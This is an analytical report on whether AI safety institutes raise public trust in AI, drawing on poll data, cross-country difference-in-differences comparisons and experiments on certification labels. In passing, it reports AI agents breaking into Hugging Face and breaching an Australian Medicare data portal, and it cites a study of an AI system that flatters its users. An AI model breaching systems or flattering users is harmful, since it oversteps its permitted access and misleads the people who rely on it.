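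By 2026, familiarity with AI no longer reliably made people like it more. King's College London found that the youngest adults were more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but also saw more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of the study, said the findings contradict technology companies' common assumption that the people most familiar with a product will like it most. ONS surveys showed a similar pattern as people got to know AI. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them fell from 47% to 37%. The share who disagreed nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, while the share who agreed stayed about the same.

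**Worry about jobs.** The share of people who told the ONS that employment was an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their own job at risk. A weak job market can make people resent a technology that seems to threaten their work, even if it is becoming safer. This would make the British institute look worse than it is, since it has no power over hiring. Some of the worry about employment is presumably a result of AI, so worry about jobs can't be fully separated from opinion of AI.

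In the summer of 2026, the media reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

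News like this probably lowers trust and makes the institutes look like failures. Even if an institute did its job well, a story that most of the country followed could have obscured its effect on opinion. Yet after weeks of alarming headlines, the share seeing a negative impact in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was only 3 points higher than in August. If news that reached 69% of people can't produce a clearly measurable change in a poll of that size within a month, a testing institute's routine publications are very unlikely to.

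These events can't explain the rise in British pessimism, because ONS and Deltapoll finished their British interviews in June 2026 and the break-in became public only shortly before August. The incidents added to a pessimism that was already common in the United States too. In February and March, 42% of respondents there told Annenberg they expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 17% who expected a positive one.

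The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 could have misled researchers in the other direction. If it reassured people, a later survey might seem to show that the American testing centre had raised trust when the accord had done so. The effect may have been small, because many people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A voluntary arrangement is unlikely to win over people who feel that way, and it may even have alarmed some of them, as precautions sometimes do. The two autumn polls don't settle the matter because they asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a change in opinion.

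When an institute changes its name, tracking polls that ask about it have to change their wording, and the new name alone may change the answers. The British polls by ControlAI and Diffusion, for example, used different names for the same institute. The direction of the error is hard to predict. "Security" may sound more serious to some people and less friendly to others, and an American centre with "Super Intelligence" in its name may remind people of what they fear. Questions about AI in general are much less likely to be affected, because few people follow what the institutes are called.

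### Reading a change correctly

A before-and-after comparison leaves the counterfactual unknown. In the ONS series, the share of people seeing more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. Every row of this table is consistent with that result:

| Share in June 2026 without the institute | Actual share | Effect of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 38% | Raised concern by 5 points |
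| 38% | 38% | None |
| 43% | 38% | Lowered concern by 5 points |

The data can't show which row is true. The bottom row would be a success for the institute. Fake videos, fears about jobs and warnings from researchers might have pushed the share to 43% if the institute hadn't held it at 38%, but headlines would still report that concern had risen by 13 points. The top row is also possible if the institute's own findings worried people.

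The comparison disproves the claim that the British public has become more comfortable with AI since the institute opened. A minister could still argue that the institute helped, but would need evidence that opinion would otherwise have become even worse.

It also limits how large the effect could plausibly be. If the institute had lowered concern by 20 points, the share would otherwise have risen from 25% to 58% in under two years. That would be an extraordinary shift, and it is very hard to believe that a body few people know about prevented it. But an effect of 1 or 2 points in either direction would be invisible here.

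The institute existed throughout the period, but the share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose by 6 points in the 21 months to August 2025 and by another 7 points in the next ten months. The institute's mere existence can't explain why opinion worsened faster in its third year than in its first. Something else must have changed, either in the institute's work or, more likely, in the world around it. Events that reached many countries at once, such as new chatbots, fake videos and well-publicised warnings, would also have affected opinion in places without an institute.

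## Countries with and without an institute

Researchers can estimate how British opinion would have changed without the institute by looking at countries that didn't have one during the same years. The change in British opinion looks worse when compared with New Zealand and Australia than it does alone. Across 29 countries, though, opinion changed by about the same amount on average in countries with an institute as in those without one.

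### Trust in 2025

In the spring of 2025, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, according to Ipsos (2025). Both countries had an institute, so having one doesn't guarantee high trust.

The survey is part of the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly poll that covered 30 countries in 2025. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) adds a separate poll of 1,002 New Zealanders, bringing the total to 31 countries. The table groups the countries by whether they had an institute at the time.

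| Countries with | Number | Average trust | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own institute | 8 | 47% | United States, 31% | Singapore, 81% |
| Only the EU AI Office | 9 | 49% | Hungary, 33% | Poland, 61% |
| Neither | 14 | 60% | Australia, 46% | Indonesia, 76% |

In the table, trust is 13 points lower in the countries with institutes, but there was a similar gap before any institute existed. In the Monitor's mid-2023 wave, an average of 51% in the eight countries that later founded institutes thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 63% in the 13 participating countries with neither kind of body, according to figures in Ipsos (2024). The two questions differ, but the countries that founded institutes were evidently less keen on AI to begin with, so the gap in the table is not good evidence that founding an institute lowers trust.

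Governments' reasons for founding an institute, or not founding one, may be connected with public opinion. Most of the eight are rich countries with AI companies of their own or close ties to them, and in several the public was nervous about AI. Many in the last row are middle-income countries where people hope AI will make them better off. Ipsos found that people in the countries most positive about AI were much more likely to expect it to improve their country's economy.

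General trust probably explains part of the gap between Singapore and the United States. In the same survey, 71% of Singaporeans and 33% of Americans trusted other people not to discriminate against any group, a question unrelated to testing AI. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) found in a survey that adults living in Singapore trusted their government, local universities and the armed forces to oversee AI. People who trust the armed forces to do this probably have confidence in Singapore's institutions in general, and few are likely to be thinking of the safety institute.

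Agreement bias may also be stronger in some countries than in others. In Singapore, 58% said AI products made them nervous and 67% said AI products made them excited, so at least 25% agreed with both. In the United States, the figures were 64% and 38%, so the overlap could be as small as 2%. Singaporeans may simply be more likely to have mixed feelings. But if they also agree more readily in general, their 81% is inflated compared with the American 31%.

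The samples also differ. Ipsos treats its American sample as representative of adults under 75, but warns that its Singaporean sample is more urban, more educated or richer than the population. None of these problems alone could explain the 50-point gap, but together they make it impossible to say how much of it, if any, is due to the two institutes.

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries in the same spring, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States. Concern about AI varied just as much among countries with institutes. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea, which both had institutes, and 48% in Brazil and 24% in Nigeria, which had none.

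Pew Research Center reports that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI effectively than trusted the United States or China. Answering style does not explain this result well, because the same people rated all four. But the result is weak evidence about trust in the EU AI Office or the American testing centre. Someone in Mexico who trusts the EU more than the United States is probably judging two governments, and may never have heard of either body.

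### Subtracting New Zealand from Britain

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a country without an institute from the change over the same period in a country that got one. This removes any constant difference between the two countries. If Britons are always 5 points less willing than New Zealanders to agree with a positive statement, that gap affects the British figures both before and after, so it cancels out when the change is calculated. Events that affect both countries equally, such as the worldwide release of a new chatbot, also cancel out.

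Ipsos's question about trusting the government to regulate AI would be the natural one to use, but Ipsos didn't repeat it in 2026. The best available question with a long enough history is whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In Britain, the share who agreed fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). New Zealand has no institute, and its share rose from 44% to 46% over the same three years, according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). The calculation is:

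(38 − 46) − (46 − 44) = −8 − 2 = −10

British opinion worsened by 10 points relative to New Zealand's and by 11 points relative to Australia's. Australia had no institute for most of the period, and its share rose from 40% to 43%.

Ipsos puts the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 at plus or minus 3.5 points. The calculation uses four samples, so their errors have to be combined by squaring each margin, adding the squares and taking the square root:

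√(3.5² + 3.5² + 3.5² + 3.5²) = 7

If each sample had about 1,000 people, the result is −10 points, plus or minus 7. The fall relative to New Zealand is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

The Monitor also has two questions about trust that it asked in both years. They give smaller differences:

| Share who agree, 2023 and 2026 | Britain | New Zealand | Australia | Britain minus New Zealand | Britain minus Australia |
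|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46%, 38% | 44%, 46% | 40%, 43% | −10 | −11 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 47%, 38% | 45%, 40% | 44%, 43% | −4 | −8 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 42%, 37% | 42%, 39% | 38%, 37% | −2 | −4 |

All six differences are negative, which counts against the idea that the British institute raised trust. However, three of the four differences on trust are smaller than the 7-point margin, and the fourth is barely larger. Britons clearly became less convinced of AI's benefits than New Zealanders and Australians did, but the evidence that they also lost more trust is much weaker.

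### Why the result may not be due to the institute

The calculation shows the institute's effect only if the two countries had parallel trends, meaning that Britain's figure would have changed by as much as New Zealand's if Britain had never founded an institute. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two countries' figures changed by similar amounts for several years beforehand, since they would then probably have continued to do so.

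This check is almost impossible with the Monitor's data. The survey began in 2022, so only two waves came before the institutes, and ChatGPT was released between them. Ipsos says attitudes changed suddenly between those two waves and have shifted little since. A single jump caused by a new product is a poor guide to how attitudes in two countries would normally change.

The timing of the British fall also fits poorly with the idea that the institute caused it. The share seeing more benefits was still 46% in spring 2024, about six months after the institute opened, and fell to 43% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The institute could have had a delayed effect, for example if its later findings worried people, but anything else that happened in Britain after spring 2024 could explain the fall just as well. Subtracting New Zealand's change does not eliminate the effect of events that had less impact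 there, or none.

As another check, the same calculation can be done for countries that never had an institute, where the result should be close to zero. In Brazil, the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell from 64% to 56%, as large a drop as in Britain, so subtracting New Zealand's change again gives −10. In Mexico, the share fell by 7 points. Opinion in a single country can evidently move this much relative to New Zealand for reasons other than an institute.

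The United States is a useful comparison because it founded its institute in the same month as Britain. Its share rose from 37% to 38%, 1 point less than New Zealand's rise. If having an institute had lowered British opinion by 10 points, we would expect the American institute to have lowered opinion somewhat too. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two institutes differ and the change of president shifted American opinion of AI regulation in both directions. But it makes a cause specific to Britain more likely than an effect of institutes in general.

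Comparing groups of countries reduces the influence of any one country. The next table covers the 29 countries with comparable Ipsos figures for 2023 and 2026. France, which has its own institute and is also covered by the EU AI Office, is counted in the first row.

| Countries with | Number | Average change, 2023–2026 | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own institute | 7 | −1 point | Britain, −8 | Singapore, +4 |
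| Only the EU AI Office | 9 | +1 point | Germany and the Netherlands, −5 | Sweden, +8 |
| Neither for most of the period | 13 | 0 points | Brazil, −8 | South Africa, +7 |

The average change was close to zero in every row. Countries with their own institute did about 1 point worse than those with neither, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way because results varied between countries. This comparison would almost certainly have detected an effect if institutes raised this measure of opinion by 10 points everywhere, but it would not have detected a rise or fall of 2 points.

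That is probably the fairest reading of the Ipsos data, but it has a weakness that adding more countries wouldn't fix. People in Auckland use many of the same chatbots as people in London. If British testers found a fault and a company repaired it, New Zealanders would benefit too, even though they have no institute. Any resulting rise in trust would occur in both countries, so the subtraction would remove it. The method can detect only effects that occur mostly in the institute's own country, such as reassurance from knowing that one's own government is checking.

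### Australia before and after its announcement

Australia is a second test case because its government announced an institute in November 2025, between two Ipsos surveys of Australians. The first ran from 21 March to 4 April 2025 and the second from 20 March to 3 April 2026. New Zealand is again the natural comparison.

| Share who agree, 2025 and 2026 | Australia | New Zealand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
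| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 47%, 43% | 47%, 46% | −3 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 40%, 43% | 43%, 40% | +6 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 33%, 37% | 39%, 39% | +4 |

With about 1,000 people in each sample, the margin is again 7 points. None of the three differences is larger than that, and they point in different directions. The figures are therefore too weak to show that the announcement alarmed Australians, as the first row might suggest, or reassured them, as the second might.

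The first row also depends heavily on the starting year. The Australian share was 44% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If the 2025 sample was unusually positive, some of the later fall is a return to normal. Measured from 2024, the Australian share fell by 1 point and the New Zealand share by 2, so the difference changes from −3 to +1.

The apparent effect of Australia's announcement also depends on the comparison country. Britain can also serve as a comparison because it already had an institute in both years and announced nothing new. Its share fell by 5 points between 2025 and 2026, 1 point more than Australia's. The announcement therefore looks slightly harmful compared with New Zealand and slightly helpful compared with Britain.

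Small changes in the New Zealand survey add to the uncertainty. In 2025 Ipsos polled New Zealanders in the last week of May, about two months after it polled Australians, and included only people aged 18 and over. In 2026 it polled both countries at the same time and included New Zealanders aged 16 to 74. These changes are unlikely to have moved the results by much, but even a small shift could produce a 3-point difference.

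The second wave came about four months after the announcement. The institute had hardly had time to test anything, and probably few Australians knew about it, so even a perfect survey might have found no effect. The 2026 figures are more useful as a baseline for later waves.

Those later waves will have a serious confound. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nearly everyone in Australia uses Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach could easily lower trust that companies will protect personal data, which would make the institute appear to have failed. It could also make the institute better known, and perhaps more trusted if people thought it had responded well.

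Subtracting New Zealand would not solve this, because the breach did not involve New Zealand's own health system and probably affected opinion there less.

### Changing samples and a shared office

The share of Indians who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks was 67% in spring 2025 and 80% a year later. The survey's method changed between those dates, so the 13-point difference can't be reliably credited to the institute the government announced in January 2025.

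In 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, but in 2026 it interviewed about 1,000 people, all online. People who answer online surveys in India are likely to be richer and more used to technology than people interviewed in person. Ipsos's 2026 report leaves the earlier Indian figures blank, apparently because Ipsos considers the two samples too different to compare. India is therefore missing from the comparison of 29 countries.

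A change in the list of countries also affects the Monitor's headline average. The average share seeing more benefits than drawbacks was 56% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, but the 2026 figure includes China, at 85%, and the new Indian sample. In the 29 countries with comparable figures for both years, the average fell from 56% to 54%. Comparing Australia with the published averages would therefore mean using a fall of one point instead of two.

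Comparisons within Europe have a different problem, because EU members share the AI Office. Germany, a large European country without a well-known institute of its own, has been covered by the AI Office since 2024. Comparing it with Britain therefore means comparing two kinds of body, rather than a country with an institute and one without.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 8 points in Sweden and fell by 5 in Germany. The same EU office oversaw AI in both countries, so its existence can't explain why opinion moved in opposite directions. National news, politics, jobs or chance are more plausible explanations. The office might have raised or lowered opinion by the same amount across the EU, but the average rise was 1 point, so there is little sign of a large effect.

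The office gained its power to fine in August 2026, after all these interviews were done. The 2027 wave will be the first since that change and could be more informative about the EU than anything so far. It would still compare the EU with places that had their own AI news, which could also affect trust.

### People who trust government and countries that trust government

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether trust in public institutions and hope for AI go together. If they do, it seems to follow that a trusted institute would make people more hopeful. Surveys find that individuals who trust public institutions more also tend to be more hopeful about AI, but this pattern is less consistent across countries.

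In the OECD's 2025 survey, people who trusted their government were more hopeful about its use of AI than people who did not. Yet countries with high trust in government were not more hopeful than countries with low trust. These findings can both be true, as an example with two invented countries shows:

| | Trust government | Hopeful among those who trust | Hopeful among the rest | Hopeful overall |
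|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Country B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 39% |

In both countries, people who trust the government are far more hopeful about AI than those who don't. Country A has more than twice as many people who trust the government, but it is less hopeful overall because both groups are less hopeful there than in Country B. Perhaps Country A's public services already work well, so people see less for AI to improve. Country B might have long queues and unhelpful officials, so even people who distrust the government would like AI to do the officials' work.

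People who trust their government might be more hopeful about AI for other reasons, such as general optimism, a good job or support for the party in power. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that distrustful people would become equally hopeful if they came to trust their government.

Ipsos found in 2025 that many of the countries most excited about AI also had high trust in their government to regulate it, and suggested that low trust might explain some of the nervousness in the United States. Japan doesn't fit this explanation well. Only 32% of Japanese people trusted their government to regulate AI, almost the same as in the United States, but 29% were nervous about AI products, compared with 64% of Americans. Differences in how people in each country tend to answer surveys may also create part of the link between excitement and trust. The OECD's questions, which used a scale from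 0 to 10, are less susceptible to this problem.

Within Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 survey found a pattern like the OECD's, with people who trusted public institutions more tending to be more enthusiastic about AI. Differences between countries can't explain this result, but differences between people could. For example, someone with a secure professional job may have good experiences of both public services and AI tools at work. Enthusiasm for AI could also increase trust in institutions. Both surveys compared different people at one time, so neither shows what happens when the same person comes to trust institutions more.

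Even if trust in institutions did cause enthusiasm for AI, one new institute would probably have a small effect. Suppose 60% of people who trust public institutions are enthusiastic about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else, and the whole gap is due to trust. An institute that persuaded another 3% of the population to trust public institutions would raise the share of people enthusiastic about AI by 0.6 percentage points.

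## Experiments that tell people about oversight

In late 2024, 72% of people in the UK said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. This figure shows how people expect to react, so it doesn't prove that oversight raises trust. When researchers tell people that someone has checked an AI system and then measure their trust, the effects are fairly small, and some studies find none.

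### What people predict about themselves

The 72% comes from the second wave of the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, which ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024. According to Modhvadia, respondents could choose as many answers as they liked to a question about what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. Laws and regulations were the most common choice, up from 62% in the first wave.

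In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute said that funding regulators to build up their AI expertise "should foster public trust". She may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for her claim.

Choosing an answer has no consequences for the person, and it doesn't show how much more comfortable they would be. Someone who would become only slightly less uncomfortable counts the same as someone whose worries would disappear. People also have to imagine the laws, and they can imagine ones they like, while real laws have loopholes and take years to enforce. The answers are about laws rather than testing institutes.

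Some people probably chose the answer to say that they want regulation, without thinking about how they would feel once they had it. Diffusion's report *What the UK public thinks about AI* cites the 62% and 72% as support for AI regulation. The question wasn't about support, but many people may have meant their answer that way.

The 10-point rise is also hard to interpret. The first wave took place in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Modhvadia treats comparisons between the waves as signs of a trend, without calling them conclusive. Concern also rose about all six uses of AI that appeared in both waves. People who are already comfortable with AI have little reason to say what would make them more comfortable, so the share choosing laws could have risen because more people had become uncomfortable.

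People can also want a check that doesn't change how much they trust AI. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) studied how seals on AI systems affected trust. Participants understood verification seals the least, yet they wanted verification the most. The seals generally made no difference to how much they trusted the AI. Similarly, a 2020 study by Todd and Seay, cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), found that about 71% of investors who had used automated investment advice considered certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. A survey that asked people only what they wanted would have led researchers to expect seals to raise trust.

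### Certification labels

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents get a piece of information, ask everyone the same question and compare the answers. This method doesn't rely on people's predictions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so any difference too large to be luck should come from the information. Such experiments are a minority in this field, making up 12.4% (about 31) of the 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*.

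An early study of AI certification used a similar method but had no random groups. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate, and rated the same AI again, knowing that it had earned the label.

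| Use of AI | Trust without label | Trust with label | Rise | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | ±2.0 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | ±1.5 |

The rises are too large to be chance, but the survey's design may have caused part of them. Between the two ratings, participants rated how important the label's criteria were and said whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. 71% said it would. Minutes later they rated the same AI again, and anyone who had just said yes would have looked inconsistent giving the same score. A comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label would have shown how much scores rise anyway. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that future studies use separate groups.

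The same study shows how most people can predict that they would trust AI more even when the average effect is modest. If 71% of people each raised their score by 13 points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by about 9 points. "Seven in ten would trust it more" and "trust rose by 9 points out of 100" could describe the same people, but the first sounds much more impressive.

The largest standardised effect size that Scharowski and colleagues published was 0.51. They seem to have divided the average rise by how much the rises varied from person to person. Studies with separate groups usually divide by how much the ratings themselves vary. That method gives the 9-point rise an effect size of about 0.30, which is the better figure to compare with the experiments below.

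People may not have been right to trust the labelled AI more. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label gave no accuracy figures and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". About half of the survey participants chose medical diagnosis as their high-stakes use. Someone who trusts a diagnosis more because the company encrypts its data is mistaken, since encryption doesn't make a diagnosis correct.

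Some researchers think a label's effect depends on how trustworthy the system already seems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes a "trust tipping point" above which labels stop adding trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, suggests instead that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme. In the Swiss results, trust rose more where it started lower. This seems to fit a tipping point, but it may only reflect that people who start at 49 have more room to go up than people who start at 67. In both cases the label closed about a fifth of the gap to 100.

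In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, trust did rise among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. This is their most relevant finding for safety institutes, and it is what we would expect to see if trust transfers. But the study didn't randomly assign people to trust the issuer, and people who trust certifiers may be more easily reassured in general. The finding is still bad news for an institute most people haven't heard of, because they have no trust in it to transfer.

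### Who does the checking

The best large experiment on how people react to the organisation behind an AI system is about policing. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 American adults between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read one of eight randomly assigned descriptions of a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The descriptions varied in three ways:

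- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The tool either predicted where crime would happen or looked for misconduct by officers.
- Half of the descriptions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully but hoped to have them later.

Everyone also read that some researchers and non-profits thought such tools could make errors and violate privacy. People then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted the agency to use the tool responsibly.

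Trust was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, with a margin of error of about 0.08 and a standardised effect of 0.24. The admission about expertise made no clear difference. It changed trust by −0.02 points among people who read about the FBI, with a margin of error of about 0.12, and the result for sheriffs was just as close to zero.

Surprisingly, people trusted an agency just as much after it admitted that it lacked the expertise for its own tool. If people react to safety institutes in the same way, hiring excellent scientists would do little for public trust, even if the government publicized it. However, the admission was a single mild sentence, and some people may have skimmed past it. Also, the agencies were using AI, whereas an institute tests it, and people may care more about expertise when testing is the whole job.

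The agency's name also affected trust differently by party. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff 0.09 points less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans. An experiment that named the American testing centre could easily produce a similar partisan split.

Most evidence on whether people prefer government, independent or company testers comes from asking them. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Their interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the firms they check. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) agreed less, with some preferring self-certification and others a third party. These answers favour government institutes over company testing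 but, like answers to the comfort question, they don't show how much more people would trust a chatbot after a government test than after a company's own test.

### Missing safeguards and disclosed flaws

People may react more strongly to hearing that nobody is checking AI than to hearing that somebody is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a small experiment that allows this comparison. Members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could feel things. One random group read that there were safeguards, another read that there were none, and a control group read neither. The experiment measured support for such a system, which is related to trust but not the same.

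| Group | People | Support | Oppose | Average, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 250 | 42% | 34% | 0.04 |
| Safeguards | 260 | 48% | 30% | 0.25 |
| No safeguards | 258 | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |

Safeguards raised the average by 0.21, with a margin of error of about 0.24, so the true effect could be zero. The absence of safeguards lowered it by 0.74, with a margin of about 0.23. The averages leave out people who answered "don't know".

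One explanation is that many people in the control group already assumed that a large company would have safeguards, so telling people about them added little. People might assume the same about AI today. If so, learning that a government institute tests chatbots would change little, because they already thought that someone did, but they would be shocked to learn that nobody did. An institute could then prevent trust from falling without raising it, and polls might not show this unless the government closed the institute and people noticed.

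*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found a similar imbalance in an experiment on the use of AI in three areas of government. People who read about the benefits of AI trusted government moderately more than people who read about human officials doing the same work. Trust fell substantially when people also read that AI decisions are hard to assess or contest. A safety institute might help with assessing AI, by testing it, but not with contesting its decisions.

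*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the experiment closest to an institute reporting bad news. It studied an AI system that flatters its users and randomly divided 2,610 people into four groups. The first group saw no label, and the second saw a label saying only that the system was AI. The third group's label disclosed the flattery, and the fourth group's also described its impact.

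The two labels that disclosed the flaw lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. These effects are small. If half of the people who saw no label rated the system's performance above a certain score, about 46% of those who saw a label disclosing the flaw would do so. The effect on trust in performance is also below 0.15, the threshold the study set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. The label that said only "AI" had no detectable effect.

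The warnings also had little effect on how much people followed the system's advice. A poll after such a warning might find slightly less trust, even though people were relying on the AI about as much as before. This should somewhat reassure a government that worries about frightening people away from AI, but concern one that wants people to be careful with a flawed product.

The labels didn't present the flaw as a government tester's finding. People might take a warning from Britain's institute more seriously, and evening news coverage would probably have a larger effect than a line of text next to a chatbot.

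OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises research in which unreliable AI lost more trust if it had a certificate, because the certificate had raised people's expectations. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above, but the mechanism is plausible. People are angrier when a used car breaks down if it came with a clean inspection report. If people thought an institute was vouching for a chatbot, they would partly blame the institute for the chatbot's failures, even if it had never called the chatbot safe.

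### A message test that names the British institute

In Diffusion's British survey of December 2025, respondents listened to recordings of five arguments about AI policy. As each recording played, they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it. One recording argued for making the existing AI Security Institute legally independent, with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.

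The average score for this message was 61.4 after ten seconds and 72.2 at the end. Scores rose most steeply during the 12 seconds about the new powers. In that time, they rose by 11 to 18 points in each of Diffusion's six groups of respondents, and the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

This experiment can't show whether the institute raises trust. Every respondent heard all five messages in random order, so no group went without the message about the institute. In addition, the score measures how persuasive people found an argument for changing the institute. Someone who thinks the present institute has too little power might find that argument very persuasive.

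Diffusion randomised another part of the survey. It asked each person about AI regulation in one of three versions: a neutral one, one about dependence on the United States and one about competition with China. The version about the United States raised support for regulation by 10 points nationally, and the version about China raised it by 2 points. The experiment didn't measure how people react when they learn that someone has tested an AI system.

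None of the randomised experiments described here names an AI safety institute or tells people that a government tester has found a fault. The two things that would matter most for an institute's effect on trust are therefore still untested: whether learning what it does reassures people, and whether they trust AI less when it publishes bad results.

### From an experiment to a whole country

Experiments draw participants' attention to facts that most of the public would never come across, such as an AI system having a certificate. Outside an experiment, a check can affect people's trust only if they notice it, and they may also have to trust the checker.

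About 19% of British adults told Diffusion that they had a favourable view of the AI Security Institute. If its approval of a chatbot raised trust among those people by 9 points out of 100, the same increase as the Swiss label produced, and had no effect on anyone else, average trust would rise by roughly 1.7 points. That assumes all of them heard about the approval. If only one in five did, the average would rise by roughly 0.3 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

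The effects may also fade. Scharowski and colleagues measured trust within a single 15-minute survey, and Schiff and colleagues asked about it immediately after the description. Diffusion's results suggest that opinions can shift even that quickly. Its message about innovation and growth was popular while it played, but two of the six groups rated it lower once they had time to think, and the most optimistic group rated it 10 points higher. The message about the institute held up better. Trust in an institute would have to last for months to show up in a yearly tracker, and by then people would have heard a lot of other news about AI.

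Respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The Swiss participants almost certainly guessed the purpose, since they rated the same AI with and without a label. Randomly assigning each person to one version reduces this problem, because participants don't know what the others saw. Researchers can also hide the purpose. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on how to warn people about the risks of AI health advice, told participants that it was about general attitudes to using AI for health information and explained the real aim only at the end.

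These experiments make oversight look more effective than it would be in ordinary life, because participants have to read about it and some give the answers they think the researchers want. But the experiments may also miss part of its effect. They usually give people one or two sentences, and an institute that did good work for ten years might build a reputation that a short description can't reproduce.

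The most difficult step is from trust in one product to trust in AI as a whole, because a label covers only one system. Even if institutes issued labels, people might trust the labelled products more and the others less. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label to one without. If a tenth of AI products had a label that raised trust in them by 9 points, and trust in the rest fell by 1 point, average trust across all products would not change.

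## What happened to trust when other fields got new regulators

Experiments on AI oversight measure trust within minutes, but surveys in other fields have tracked opinion for years after new regulators or stricter rules were introduced. The European Union brought in a strict data protection law in 2018, Britain founded a food safety agency in 2000, and Japan founded a nuclear regulator in 2012. Britons came to trust the food agency within about two years. But there is no good evidence in any of the three cases that the change made people much more trusting of the industry.

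### Data protection in Germany

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to know who holds their data and why, and in many cases to have it deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, slightly more than the EU AI Office can. The GDPR replaced rules from 1995 that predated most of the internet economy. No single disaster prompted the law, but two months before it took effect a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile more than 50 million Americans.

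The best evidence on the law and trust comes from a German study by Bauer and colleagues, which *Information is Power* (Farrell, 2021) describes and reanalyses. According to *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, the published record of the data, 2,095 people from an opt-in online panel answered the survey in April 2018, before the law applied. Similar numbers answered in July and in the autumn, and 1,269 took part all three times. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted organisations such as Google and Facebook not to share their personal data.

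Bauer and colleagues first compared people who heard of the GDPR between April and July with people who didn't. Trust did not rise more among those who heard of it. This difference-in-differences comparison within one country controls for the scandal fairly well, because news about Facebook could reach both groups. Its weakness is that people who notice a new law may differ from people who don't.

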